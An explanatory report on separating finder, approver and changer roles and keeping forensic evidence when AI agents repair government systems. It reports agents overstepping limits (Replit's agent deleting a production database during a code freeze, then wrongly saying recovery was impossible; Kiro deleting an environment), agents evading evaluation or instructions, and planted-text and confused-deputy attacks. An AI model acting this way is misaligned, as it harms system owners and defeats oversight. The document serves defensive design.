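# Separation of duties and forensic evidence when AI agents act in government IT systems

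## Separation of duties, production changes and forensic evidence

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete it alone. Accountants developed it to guard against fraud and error, and computer security specialists adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s. In government IT it matters most for changes to production, the live systems that staff and the public depend on. Forensic evidence is the material from which an investigator can later work out who or what changed such a system, when, and on whose authority. The two depend on each other, because to prove that it divided a task between several parties, an agency needs records that those parties could not rewrite.

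Separation of duties and forensic evidence practices were developed for human workers. In 2026 the US government began using AI to search its own software for security flaws. AI can find flaws faster than staff can approve and install the repairs. An AI agent with the right permissions could also install the repairs.

### Agents and the roles in a repair

An agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands or editing code. A surrounding program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model responds with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model's response contains no tool request.

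The model acts on a server only through the surrounding program, which logs in under an account and can do whatever that account permits. An agent whose account can only read source code has no ordinary way to alter a live website, though the strongest models are good at getting around access limits and might find another way. An agent with an administrator's password can do nearly everything the administrator can. Security engineers use the word "principal" for any identity that a system can authenticate and grant permissions to. An agent can be its own principal, or it can use an employee's account, in which case the system's records list the agent's actions under the employee's name.

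An ordinary repair might start when a benefits agency scans the code of a website where claimants upload documents. The scan finds that a visitor can read other people's documents by changing the file name in a web address. The person or program that reports the flaw is the finder. Scanners raise false alarms, so someone on the security team then checks that the flaw is real. They also merge any duplicate reports and decide how urgent the flaw is. An engineer writes a fix and tests it on a copy of the site.

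Next, the approver, who may be one manager or a board, reads the proposed change and the test results, weighs the chance that the fix will break something, and authorises it or sends it back. The changer then applies the fix to production, now mostly by starting a deployment pipeline, a program that copies the approved version of the code onto the live servers. Someone confirms that the flaw has gone and that claimants can still upload documents. The repair leaves records in several places: the original report, the code history, the approval, the pipeline's log and the servers' logs.

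Writing the fix is a fourth job, which may fall to the finder, the changer or an outside supplier. Who writes it matters less than it seems as long as the approver is someone other than the writer, but it matters much more if nobody reads the fix before it goes live.

Letting one party both find flaws and change the system to fix them creates several risks. A dishonest party can report an imaginary flaw and install a back door as the fix. Honest mistakes are more common, and an engineer who has misunderstood a flaw will probably also misunderstand whether the fix works. Combining the roles also concentrates power, because the same party knows how to break into the system and is able to alter it. An AI agent adds another risk, because it reads whatever the code and reports contain, and an attacker can plant text there in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. If the agent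 can only write reports, a successful attack of this kind produces a bad report, but if it can also change production, the attack can compromise a website.

### From bookkeeping to NIST's controls

In bookkeeping, separation of duties means that different people order goods, sign for the delivery and pay the invoice, so a thief needs an accomplice. US agencies already apply this rule to their finances under the Government Accountability Office's standards for internal control, known as the Green Book, which direct federal managers to divide the authorising, processing, recording and reviewing of transactions among different people.

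Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought a form of separation of duties into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock needing two keys is more secure than a lock needing one, because no single accident or betrayal can open it. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney treated the idea more fully in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They observed that military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing improper changes to data and had long used two methods to do so.

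Clark and Wilson describe two controls. The first, which they named the well-formed transaction, lets users change important data only through a program that somebody has certified to leave the data in a valid state. Double-entry bookkeeping similarly requires a clerk to balance each entry with another. The second control is separation of duty. Their example is a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising payment. If different people perform the steps, the books will match the goods in the warehouse unless those people conspire.

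Clark and Wilson turned this into nine rules for a computer system. The rules centre on a list of permissions, each linking a user, a certified program and the data on which that user may run it. The list then determines whether duties are separated. Let P(x) be the set of steps that party x can carry out. At a minimum, no P(x) may contain every step of the task. A stricter agency could require that no P(x) contain more than one step.

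The condition has to hold for parties, but computers grant permissions to accounts. If one administrator holds two accounts, or one agent can reach the passwords of two services, then P(x) is everything that both accounts can do together, so a permission list can look properly divided when it is not.

Two more of the nine rules bear on repairs. Whoever certifies a program may not also run it on the data it affects, so a programmer who vouches for a payroll program cannot operate the payroll. Every certified program must also write to a log that users can add to but not erase, with enough detail for someone to reconstruct the operation afterwards. The model therefore included both separation of duties and record-keeping from the start. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that the machine can enforce the list but people must judge whether it is sensible, and that collusion defeats the scheme. The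 scheme also assumes that two people will seldom make the same mistake at the same time, which is reasonable for clerks but much less so for two copies of the same AI model.

Federal agencies now follow *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current revision, the fifth, dates from 2020. Agencies must draw on the catalogue for all systems except national security systems, and NIST sets a baseline, or minimum set of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Five of the controls are the most relevant to separation of duties, production changes and forensic evidence.

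AC-5, the control on separation of duties, requires an agency to identify and document which duties need separating, then set access permissions to match. NIST's accompanying guidance says, for example, that security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. The agency otherwise decides which duties to separate, so AC-5 alone does not forbid it from letting whoever finds a flaw also install the fix.

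Under CM-3, the agency decides which kinds of change need control, reviews each proposed change with its effects on security and privacy in mind, approves or rejects it, and documents the decision. It then carries out the approved changes and keeps the records for a period it sets. NIST's guidance includes vulnerability fixes among the changes that CM-3 covers. The basic control does not specify whether a person must perform each task.

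CM-3 covers the decision to change a system, while CM-5 covers the ability to carry out that change. Under CM-5, the agency must define and enforce physical and electronic restrictions on who can change the system. Without these restrictions, an approval rule depends on voluntary compliance. NIST also offers stronger versions of CM-5, including one that requires two authorised parties for a change and another that limits the privilege of making changes in production. NIST's baselines include neither, even for high-impact systems, so they leave the two-key rule that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended optional for federal agencies.

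The last two controls concern records. AU-9 requires an agency to protect its audit logs, and the tools that produce them, from unauthorised reading, alteration and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. AU-10 covers non-repudiation, which means that whoever performed an action cannot credibly deny it later. It requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of an individual, performed actions that the agency has listed, such as approving a document. An AI agent fits NIST's description of such a process well. But AU-10 appears only in the high-impact baseline, and a record that ties an action to an employee's account does not usefully satisfy it if the employee and an agent share the account.

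### When a log becomes evidence

An audit log is a time-ordered record of who or what took which action on which system. Evidence is a record that someone outside the event can rely on to settle a question about it, whether they are a court, an inspector general or an engineer investigating why the benefits site went down. Most log entries never need to serve as evidence, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

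Suppose the server's log has a line showing that an account named "deploy" replaced the file that handles uploads at 02:14. Before relying on that line, an investigator needs to know that it has not changed since the server wrote it, a property called integrity. A common test uses a hash, a short value that a program calculates from a file's contents and that changes if anyone alters even one character. A hash taken on Tuesday can show that the file has not changed since then, but not whether someone altered it earlier. Logs that are tamper-evident from the moment of writing address this gap, because any later alteration or deletion shows up even if nothing prevented it.

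A log can have perfect integrity and still be incomplete. A log is complete if it holds every event it is meant to record, or at least if any gap would be detectable. If somebody switched logging off from 02:10 to 02:13, the remaining entries may all be genuine and still mislead.

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. If an engineer copies a log to a laptop and emails it to a contractor, who converts it to another format, each step gives an opponent grounds to argue that the copy differs from the original. Recording the time, the person and the file's hash at each handover removes most of those grounds.

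Even with all of this in order, the line at 02:14 shows only that the "deploy" account acted. It does not show whether an agent was using the account, what the agent had read just before, or who had set the task. Answering those questions requires an agent trace, which is the record of one run with its instructions, inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. It also requires a record of the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which the authority passed. An agent's closing summary of its own work is poor evidence by comparison, because the model generates it like any other text and it can leave out or misstate what the tool calls show.

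A person or AI agent that repairs a system quickly can also destroy evidence without meaning to. Installing a fix overwrites the flawed file, and restarting a server clears its memory, which may hold traces of an intruder. An agency that wants to know whether anyone exploited the flaw needs a forensic snapshot, a copy of the disk, memory or configuration from before the change.

### What the US government has deployed since April 2026

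In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it only to selected organisations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks, was not among the first to receive it. Officials soon discussed giving CISA a central role, using the model to scan other agencies' networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that technology chiefs at those agencies were meanwhile complaining that they had no clear direction on how to obtain or use the model.

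CISA got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in about the second week of June. A US official told Nextgov/FCW (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026) that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, had not yet set clear parameters for the model's use. CISA went ahead, and on 6 July Satter's Reuters report, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, described a CISA team that was scanning government code repositories with the model. Two of the three sources said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were. The sources described only scanning, and the report does not cover whether the model proposed or made repairs, or what records CISA kept of its runs.

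The governing document from this period is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Section 2(c) gave the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, 30 days to release binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and help agencies get access to advanced models. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary, working with the security agencies, the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that parties did not duplicate or obstruct one another's work, discover and validate flaws, and coordinate and prioritise "remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches".

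The order covers distributing patches but not installing them in production. It has no rule on who approves or applies a fix, or on what an agency must log when an AI model does part of the work. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so each agency still decides these matters for its own systems, within the latitude that NIST's controls allow.

The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities, and the Secretary of War promised "to relentlessly patch" them. In a fact sheet of 14 August, which Cybersecurity Dive quoted, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly as software for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication" of AI-enabled vulnerability reports. It runs inside VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to disclose flaws to software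 makers, and the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that it does not replace existing disclosure programmes. CISA's description better matches what Gold Eagle does, which is to receive findings, sort them and pass them on, while the owner of each system remains responsible for the repair.

Even that role depends on companies' willingness to report. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet when they are unsure what legal protection they would get.

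Two more products came to Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, in September. The first was MDASH, a code scanner that Microsoft opened in preview to selected customers. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that it uses more than 100 specialised agents, each looking for one category of weakness. These agents pass suspected flaws to a second group, which weighs the evidence for and against each flaw being reachable and dangerous. Where it can, the system demonstrates that an attack works. Security teams then investigate and repair the remaining flaws.

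MDASH's two groups of agents both do the finder's work inside one product. The division between them resembles separation of duties and should make the findings more reliable, but it cannot replace an approver because neither group authorises changes.

The other product, Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, goes further by letting an agency build and run its own agents. The company's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) describes these agents as systems that can use approved tools and help complete multi-step work. Whether such an agent remains a finder depends on which tools the agency approves. If they include a deployment pipeline, the agent can be a changer.

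Agencies have reasons to put it there. Flaws now arrive faster than staff can repair them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* records that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, responded at a conference in August by calling for "ruthless prioritization". Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, went further and told GovCIO Media & Research that everything from understanding a flaw to prioritising its patch has to happen "at machine speed". Federal patching deadlines add to the pressure.

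Attackers also use AI agents. On 1 December, Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA had dealt with numerous incidents involving tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion, some of them at civilian federal agencies. An investigator may now find long runs of rapid commands under a valid account in a breached server's logs, and will have to establish whether the agency's own agent or an intruder's issued them.

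## The case for human approval of every high-impact change

One view of agents in government IT is that they may find flaws, write fixes and test them, but a named person must approve any change that could do serious harm before it reaches production. The most prominent official statement of this view is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced the non-binding guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) did so the next day, about six weeks before it got full access to Mythos Preview.

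### Low-risk tasks only

The six cyber agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, the agencies suggest that organisations first ask whether they could simplify or drop the process. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

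The cyber agencies argue for human approval partly because good test results are weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. A model may behave differently under evaluation, and may bypass its instructions to reach a goal. An agent may also meet its goal in a way nobody wanted. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

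Another of their examples resembles a system that a government agency would build to install patches. An organisation gives a patching agent permission to write to any file on its devices. An insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The scenario is invented, but it supports requiring human approval, because a person who had to approve the log deletion would probably ask why a security patch required it.

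Read literally, the low-risk rule would keep agents away from most production repairs in government, since a website holding claimants' documents is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. But the same cyber agencies also describe how to approve high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect agents to encounter some. The two parts are consistent if the rule applies to tasks and the approvals apply to individual actions. An agent given a low-risk task, such as clearing temporary files from a server, may still reach a point where it could delete something important, and the agencies want controls that stop it from moving into riskier activity on its own.

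Another, more permissive reading would let an agent do high-stakes work as long as a person approves each dangerous step. The text does not clearly rule this out, and an agency that wants agents to install patches will presumably prefer it.

### Sorting actions by stakes

On either reading, someone has to decide which actions need approval. The cyber agencies assign that decision to the people who design or operate the system, and explicitly not to the agent. They do not argue the point at length, but an agent that classifies its own actions can misjudge them, and text planted by an attacker may lead it to treat a deletion as routine. A rule that people wrote before the run started is much harder to influence this way.

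Under the guidance, designers are to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is the damage an action could do. The cyber agencies do not define likelihood, but they presumably mean the chance that the action goes wrong. Reversibility is whether staff can restore the earlier state, and at what loss. The guidance has no thresholds or scoring formula, so two government agencies could follow it faithfully and classify the same action differently.

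For moderate-stakes actions, the cyber agencies would require several agents to agree. For high-stakes actions, they would also require a person's approval. They name no approval step for low-stakes actions, which an agent can evidently take within its permissions. Their examples of errors with serious consequences are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer.

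They do not work through any government cases. Applying their criteria to three changes at a benefits agency gives roughly this result:

| Change the agent wants to make | Impact if it goes wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a broken link on a public guidance page | A few readers cannot find a page | Low | Complete, within minutes | None for each change |
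| Update a software library on the staff training site | Staff lose the site for some hours | Moderate, because updates can break other code | Nearly complete, by reinstalling the old version | Several agents |
| Rewrite the access check on the site where claimants upload documents | Strangers read claimants' documents, or claimants miss deadlines | Moderate | Partial, because nobody can take back a leaked document | Several agents and a person |

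The last change might be a single line of code, but it belongs in the top tier because of the data involved. The library update would move up a tier if the training site shared a database with payroll. Sorting changes into tiers therefore depends on knowing how an agency's systems connect, and that knowledge is often incomplete for old systems.

An expected-loss calculation shows how the top tier differs from the others. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability p, causing damage D, which lasts until staff undo the action, and damage R, which nobody can undo. The expected loss is p(D + R). If a reviewer catches a share c of bad changes, and k is the burden of review (including the harm from leaving a flaw open while the change waits), then review is worthwhile when cp(D + R) > k. By this test, a reliable enough agent would eventually qualify for an exemption from review, even for dangerous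 actions, because p would be tiny.

The cyber agencies allow no such exemption. They want operators to prevent agents from taking any high-impact action without prior human approval, however good the agent's record. They favour expanding an agent's autonomy gradually as evaluation results come in, but "whilst maintaining human oversight". The best defence of the fixed rule is that nobody can yet estimate p well. The agencies themselves say that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. When p is uncertain and R is large, a calculation that exempts the agent is weak grounds for doing so.

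The moderate tier is harder to defend. The cyber agencies would separate agents' roles, so that one agent reads a system and another acts on it. But they do not ask for the approving agents to run on different models, so those agents may all make the same mistake. An agency that sorts too many actions into this tier removes people from decisions that need them, and one that sorts too many into the top tier overloads its reviewers.

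### The Australian Government's addendum

A month later, Australia's civilian technology adviser took a less strict approach. On 4 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum describes its contents as best-practice guidance, which the DTA expects agencies to apply together with the standard. Some criteria use the word "must" and others "should".

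Two of the "must" criteria in the chapter *Whole of AI lifecycle* require agencies to make a human accountable for decisions that result from agents, and to maintain oversight with a human either in the loop or on the loop. According to the *Background* chapter, a human in the loop approves sensitive actions beforehand, while a human on the loop supervises in real time and can pause or override the agent. The chapter also lists a third mode, human out of the loop, which consists of periodic audits and checks on a sample of completed actions. The oversight criterion mentions only the first two modes, so auditing afterwards can presumably supplement them but not replace them.

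The addendum therefore permits live supervision for actions where the six cyber agencies insist on prior approval. In the *Introduction*, the Digital Transformation Agency uses the human on the loop as its example of good oversight. For irreversible or high-risk actions, it suggests a process that lets people intervene, which is weaker than requiring their consent. Supervision can work when an action is slow or easy to undo, but it is little help when an agent deletes a database before anyone can read an alert. The cyber agencies warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them.

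The *Design* chapter says agencies "should" maintain approvals for agents' use of high-impact tools, build the workflow so that agents cannot bypass them, and provide for human review at decision points. Fail-safes such as automatic rollback and requirements for kill switches come under "must". The Digital Transformation Agency thus relies more on stopping and reversing bad actions than on preventing them. *Monitor* likewise advises close monitoring of an agent that is not permitted to delete audit logs, whereas the cyber agencies would send each deletion request to a person.

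The two documents also differ in what they treat as sensitive. The cyber agencies list technical operations, while Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of actions that need pre-approval, but not software repairs. The agency's underlying technical standard helps somewhat by requiring production deployments to go through change management, with impact assessment, testing and approvals. But that criterion is about putting an AI system into production, and it is much less clear that it covers a patch an agent applies to another system.

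The Digital Transformation Agency justifies the looser approach by arguing that different uses need different levels of control. It hopes agents will speed up high-volume work that follows fixed rules, and requiring prior approval of every step would remove much of that benefit. But repairing production systems is a different kind of work, and an Australian agency that follows both documents would have to meet the stricter one when an AI agent changes a live system.

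### The argument from accountability

Supporters of human approval also argue that it makes a person accountable for each high-impact change, which matters however often agents make mistakes. If a repair takes down a benefits website, the head of the agency can ask the official who approved it what they read and why they agreed, and discipline them if the answer is bad. An inspector general or a legislative committee can ask the same questions. Anyone can question an agent too, but its reply is only more model output, and nobody can discipline it. If no person approved the change, an inquiry may find nobody who can explain why it went ahead.

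Research on public administration gives this argument some theoretical support. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) treats correctly attributed responsibility as fundamental to a bureaucracy's legitimacy, and concludes that agents will succeed there only with carefully designed accountability mechanisms. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that a bureaucracy can be legitimate if everyone in it who bears moral responsibility answers to elected officials. It introduces the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which nobody is accountable, and attributes them to design decisions rather than to anything inherent in AI.

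The six cyber agencies give an example of how such a sink might form. Several agents work together to approve payments or update records, with one planning, another retrieving information and another acting. When a wrong payment goes out, investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error, because each agent handled only a narrow part of the task and the logs are fragmented. If human approval were required, at least one person would have agreed to the payment.

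But accountability does not strictly require prior approval. The Digital Transformation Agency wants a human accountable even when agents make decisions autonomously over many steps, and its guidance on *Accountability* asks agencies to keep themselves or the relevant decision-maker responsible. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* likewise tells departments to consider agents only if they have clearly designated who is accountable. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never saw. If ethics sinks come from design, an agency might avoid them by naming an owner for each agent and keeping good records.

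Supporters can reply that the owner and the approver answer for different things. The owner can explain why the agency deployed the agent and what limits it set, but never saw the particular change and cannot explain why it looked safe, as the approver can. This reply is persuasive for a modest number of serious changes. It is much weaker if one official approves hundreds a day, because an official who signs without reading a change can be blamed for it but has applied very little judgement to it.

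There is no direct evidence on the effects of requiring human approval for agents' high-impact changes. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), a review of research in the field, found no studies of agents among the papers it covered. The review also cautions against applying findings about chatbots to agents, because a person can check each chatbot answer, while an agent acts across several systems without review at each step. Mandatory approval would restore some of that checking, but none of the reviewed papers measured whether it makes officials more accountable in practice.

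### What happened at Replit and Amazon

Supporters can also point to experience, mostly at companies. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr, nine days into the work the agent's queries came back empty, and it then ran destructive commands that deleted the production database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing.

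SaaStr had not realised that the test and live versions of its application shared one database. After the deletion, the agent said that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it manually (Fortune, 2025). In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit then began separating development and production databases, improved its tools for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

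An approval step enforced by software outside the model would almost certainly have prevented the deletion, because Lemkin had forbidden all changes and had no reason to approve one that day. The eleven warnings did not prevent it because they were only text in the model's input, and the agent could still run the command. An instruction to ask for approval before deleting anything would have had the same weakness.

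Separate databases would also have protected the records, without anyone having to approve anything. SaaStr called for both isolated production systems and human approval of destructive actions. Replit now has both in some form. Its agent cannot modify the production database, and when a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only once the user approves.

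The second case involved Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and its coding agent Kiro. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter who described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, although they normally would.

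Amazon rejected this account and attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. It added that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The Decoder identified the region as one of two in mainland China. The Financial Times' sources also described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

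The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests, because both are consistent with one person's permissions having been enough to let an agent delete a live environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Even the default setting would have been a weak safeguard, because the engineer who set the task would also have authorised the action. A colleague who had to approve a plan to delete and recreate a customer-facing system would have had a good chance of stopping it. Whether or not the cause was user error, Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which is a form of human approval.

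The evidence from a later report about Amazon's retail business is less clear. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times account of internal messages in which an Amazon executive planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

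These cases support a fairly narrow conclusion. Both became public because something went wrong. Nobody has published how many changes the same agents made safely, or how often engineers at the same companies broke things by hand. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Both agents ran on models from 2025, and current models might act differently. But a better model with the same permissions could still delete the same systems, and neither company required a second person to approve the change first.

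## The case for enforcing separation through permissions and deployment controls

A rule that a second person must approve each change protects a system only if nobody can make the change without that person. Many security specialists therefore want agencies to enforce separation of duties through permissions and deployment software that the agent cannot alter. They treat anything written in the agent's instructions as a supplement. The approver may still be a human, but the agency no longer relies on the agent to ask for approval, because the controls block unapproved changes to production.

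### Instructions and access controls

SaaStr's warnings failed to stop Replit's agent because they were only text in the model's input. The model bases its response on all of that input, including the code, reports and web pages that the agent reads, so an instruction can make an action less likely but cannot rule it out. With an access control, the server checks whether an account may delete a file before carrying out the request, and the result is the same whatever text led the model to make the request.

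Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" for a check that examines every request, cannot be altered by the programs it restrains, and is small enough to test thoroughly. An instruction in a prompt meets none of these requirements, because no separate program checks requests against it, text that the agent reads later may override it, and nobody can test a large model on every input it might receive.

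Account permissions are often too coarse to enforce separation on their own. For example, a database may only be able to allow or deny an account write access to a whole table. Agencies can add a policy gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or escalate each requested action. A gate could let an agent correct one claimant's address but refuse a command that would change ten thousand addresses.

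Permissions also have to be checked on every request. In a scenario from the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that initial authorisation. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses the outdated permissions to reach account-management functions, then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central service that verifies identity and authorisation for every request.

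Permissions can fail too. Amazon blamed its December 2025 outage on a misconfigured role, and a capable agent may find such errors before staff do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a flaw or obtain an orphaned credential (a working password or key that nobody manages any more).

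These warnings weaken the claim that permissions make an action impossible, but permissions still have an advantage over instructions. An engineer who finds a misconfigured permission can correct it for every agent at once and test the correction, while rewording a failed instruction may only change how often it fails. Instructions still reduce the number of harmful attempts, and NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to tell agents clearly the scope and limits of their task.

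### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles such as "finder" or "approver" and assigns principals to those roles. Researchers developed several forms of separation, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and a US standard adopted in 2004 defines the static and dynamic forms.

Static separation limits the roles a principal may hold. Let C be a set of conflicting roles, here finder, approver and changer, and let n be a whole number of at least 2. If assigned(u) is the set of roles that principal u holds, the rule is that for every u

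|assigned(u) ∩ C| < n.

With n = 2, each principal holds at most one of the three roles. With n = 3, a principal may both find flaws and approve fixes but may not also apply them. The system needs to check the rule only when an administrator assigns a role, so static separation adds little overhead and is easy to audit. But it is also rigid, so a small office whose only approver is ill cannot release anything.

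Dynamic separation limits the roles a principal may use at the same time. A session is one period of being logged in, and active(s) is the set of roles in use during session s. For every session,

|active(s) ∩ C| < n.

An engineer may now hold two conflicting roles but cannot use both in one login. This limits the damage from a mistake or a hijacked session, but it does not require a second person. The engineer can write a fix, log out, log in again as an approver and approve the same fix.

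History-based separation prevents this by taking account of what each principal has already done to the change in question. Let done(u, x) be the set of steps that principal u has carried out on change x. The system lets u carry out step t on x only if

|done(u, x) ∪ {t}| ≤ 1.

A weaker version requires only that the combined set not contain every step. Both versions allow an engineer to approve a colleague's fix on Monday and write another fix on Tuesday, but the stricter one never allows the engineer to write and approve the same fix. The drawback is that each access decision now depends on a record of earlier steps. If somebody deletes the entry showing who wrote the fix, the writer can approve it.

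Organisations adopted the flexible forms of separation largely because trained people are scarce and go on leave. But an agency can start a second agent with its own account in minutes, so it has little reason to let one agent hold two conflicting roles, even at different times. Static separation therefore suits agents and deployment software, while history-based separation suits the people who work alongside them, especially in small teams.

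### Who controls the accounts

Like Clark and Wilson's permission list, all three rules can appear to be met when one party controls several accounts. For example, an engineer might run a finder agent and an approving agent under separate accounts and also hold the password to a deployment account. This arrangement would pass the static check, but the engineer could still approve and deploy a harmful fix alone.

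The rule must therefore also cover who controls each account. A person or system controls an account if it uses the account directly, knows the account's password or key, writes the instructions for the agent that uses it, can edit that agent's code or tools, or can change the account's permissions. For each change, no person or system may control the account used for more than one of the three steps of finding, approving and applying the change.

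Almost no agency meets a strict reading of this condition, because some administrator can usually reset every password. Agencies can address this by requiring two administrators to approve any change to anyone's permissions. Neither administrator can then take over an account alone, so neither belongs to any of the sets.

Someone who lacks a permission can also use it by sending requests to an agent that has it. The joint guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker never logs in as the agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because the agent itself took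 the actions.

Agents that can delegate to one another create a similar problem. If a writing agent can get an orchestrating agent to request approval from an approving agent, the approval comes from a different account but originates with the writer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would forbid agents to change their own privileges or to delegate without approval, and would require each delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. A system that enforces separation has to follow that chain back to its start, because checking only the last account would miss the writer's role.

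Planted text also makes the condition harder to meet. If an attacker hides an instruction in a code comment, and both the finder and an approving agent follow it, the attacker temporarily controls both, which no permission list would show. This is one reason for caution about using agents as approvers, and for having software that does not interpret text at all perform the last check before production.

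### A repair to a benefits portal

Consider again the benefits agency whose document portal lets visitors read other people's files. The agency could repair the flaw as follows.

The finder is an agent that can read the portal's source code but not change it. It cannot access claimants' data or the live servers, and it can write only to a queue of flaw reports. It finds that the function that sends out documents checks whether the visitor has logged in but not whether the document belongs to that visitor. Its report gives the file, the line, a way to reproduce the problem and a suggested urgency. A member of the security team reproduces the flaw on a test copy of the portal with made-up claimant data and accepts the report.

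A second agent, with its own key and a different operator, writes the fix in the test copy. Its first version compares the visitor's claimant number with the document owner's and refuses access if they differ. An existing test then fails because caseworkers need to read documents they do not own. The agent adds a rule that lets caseworkers open documents for claims assigned to them. It also adds a test to check that one claimant cannot open another's document.

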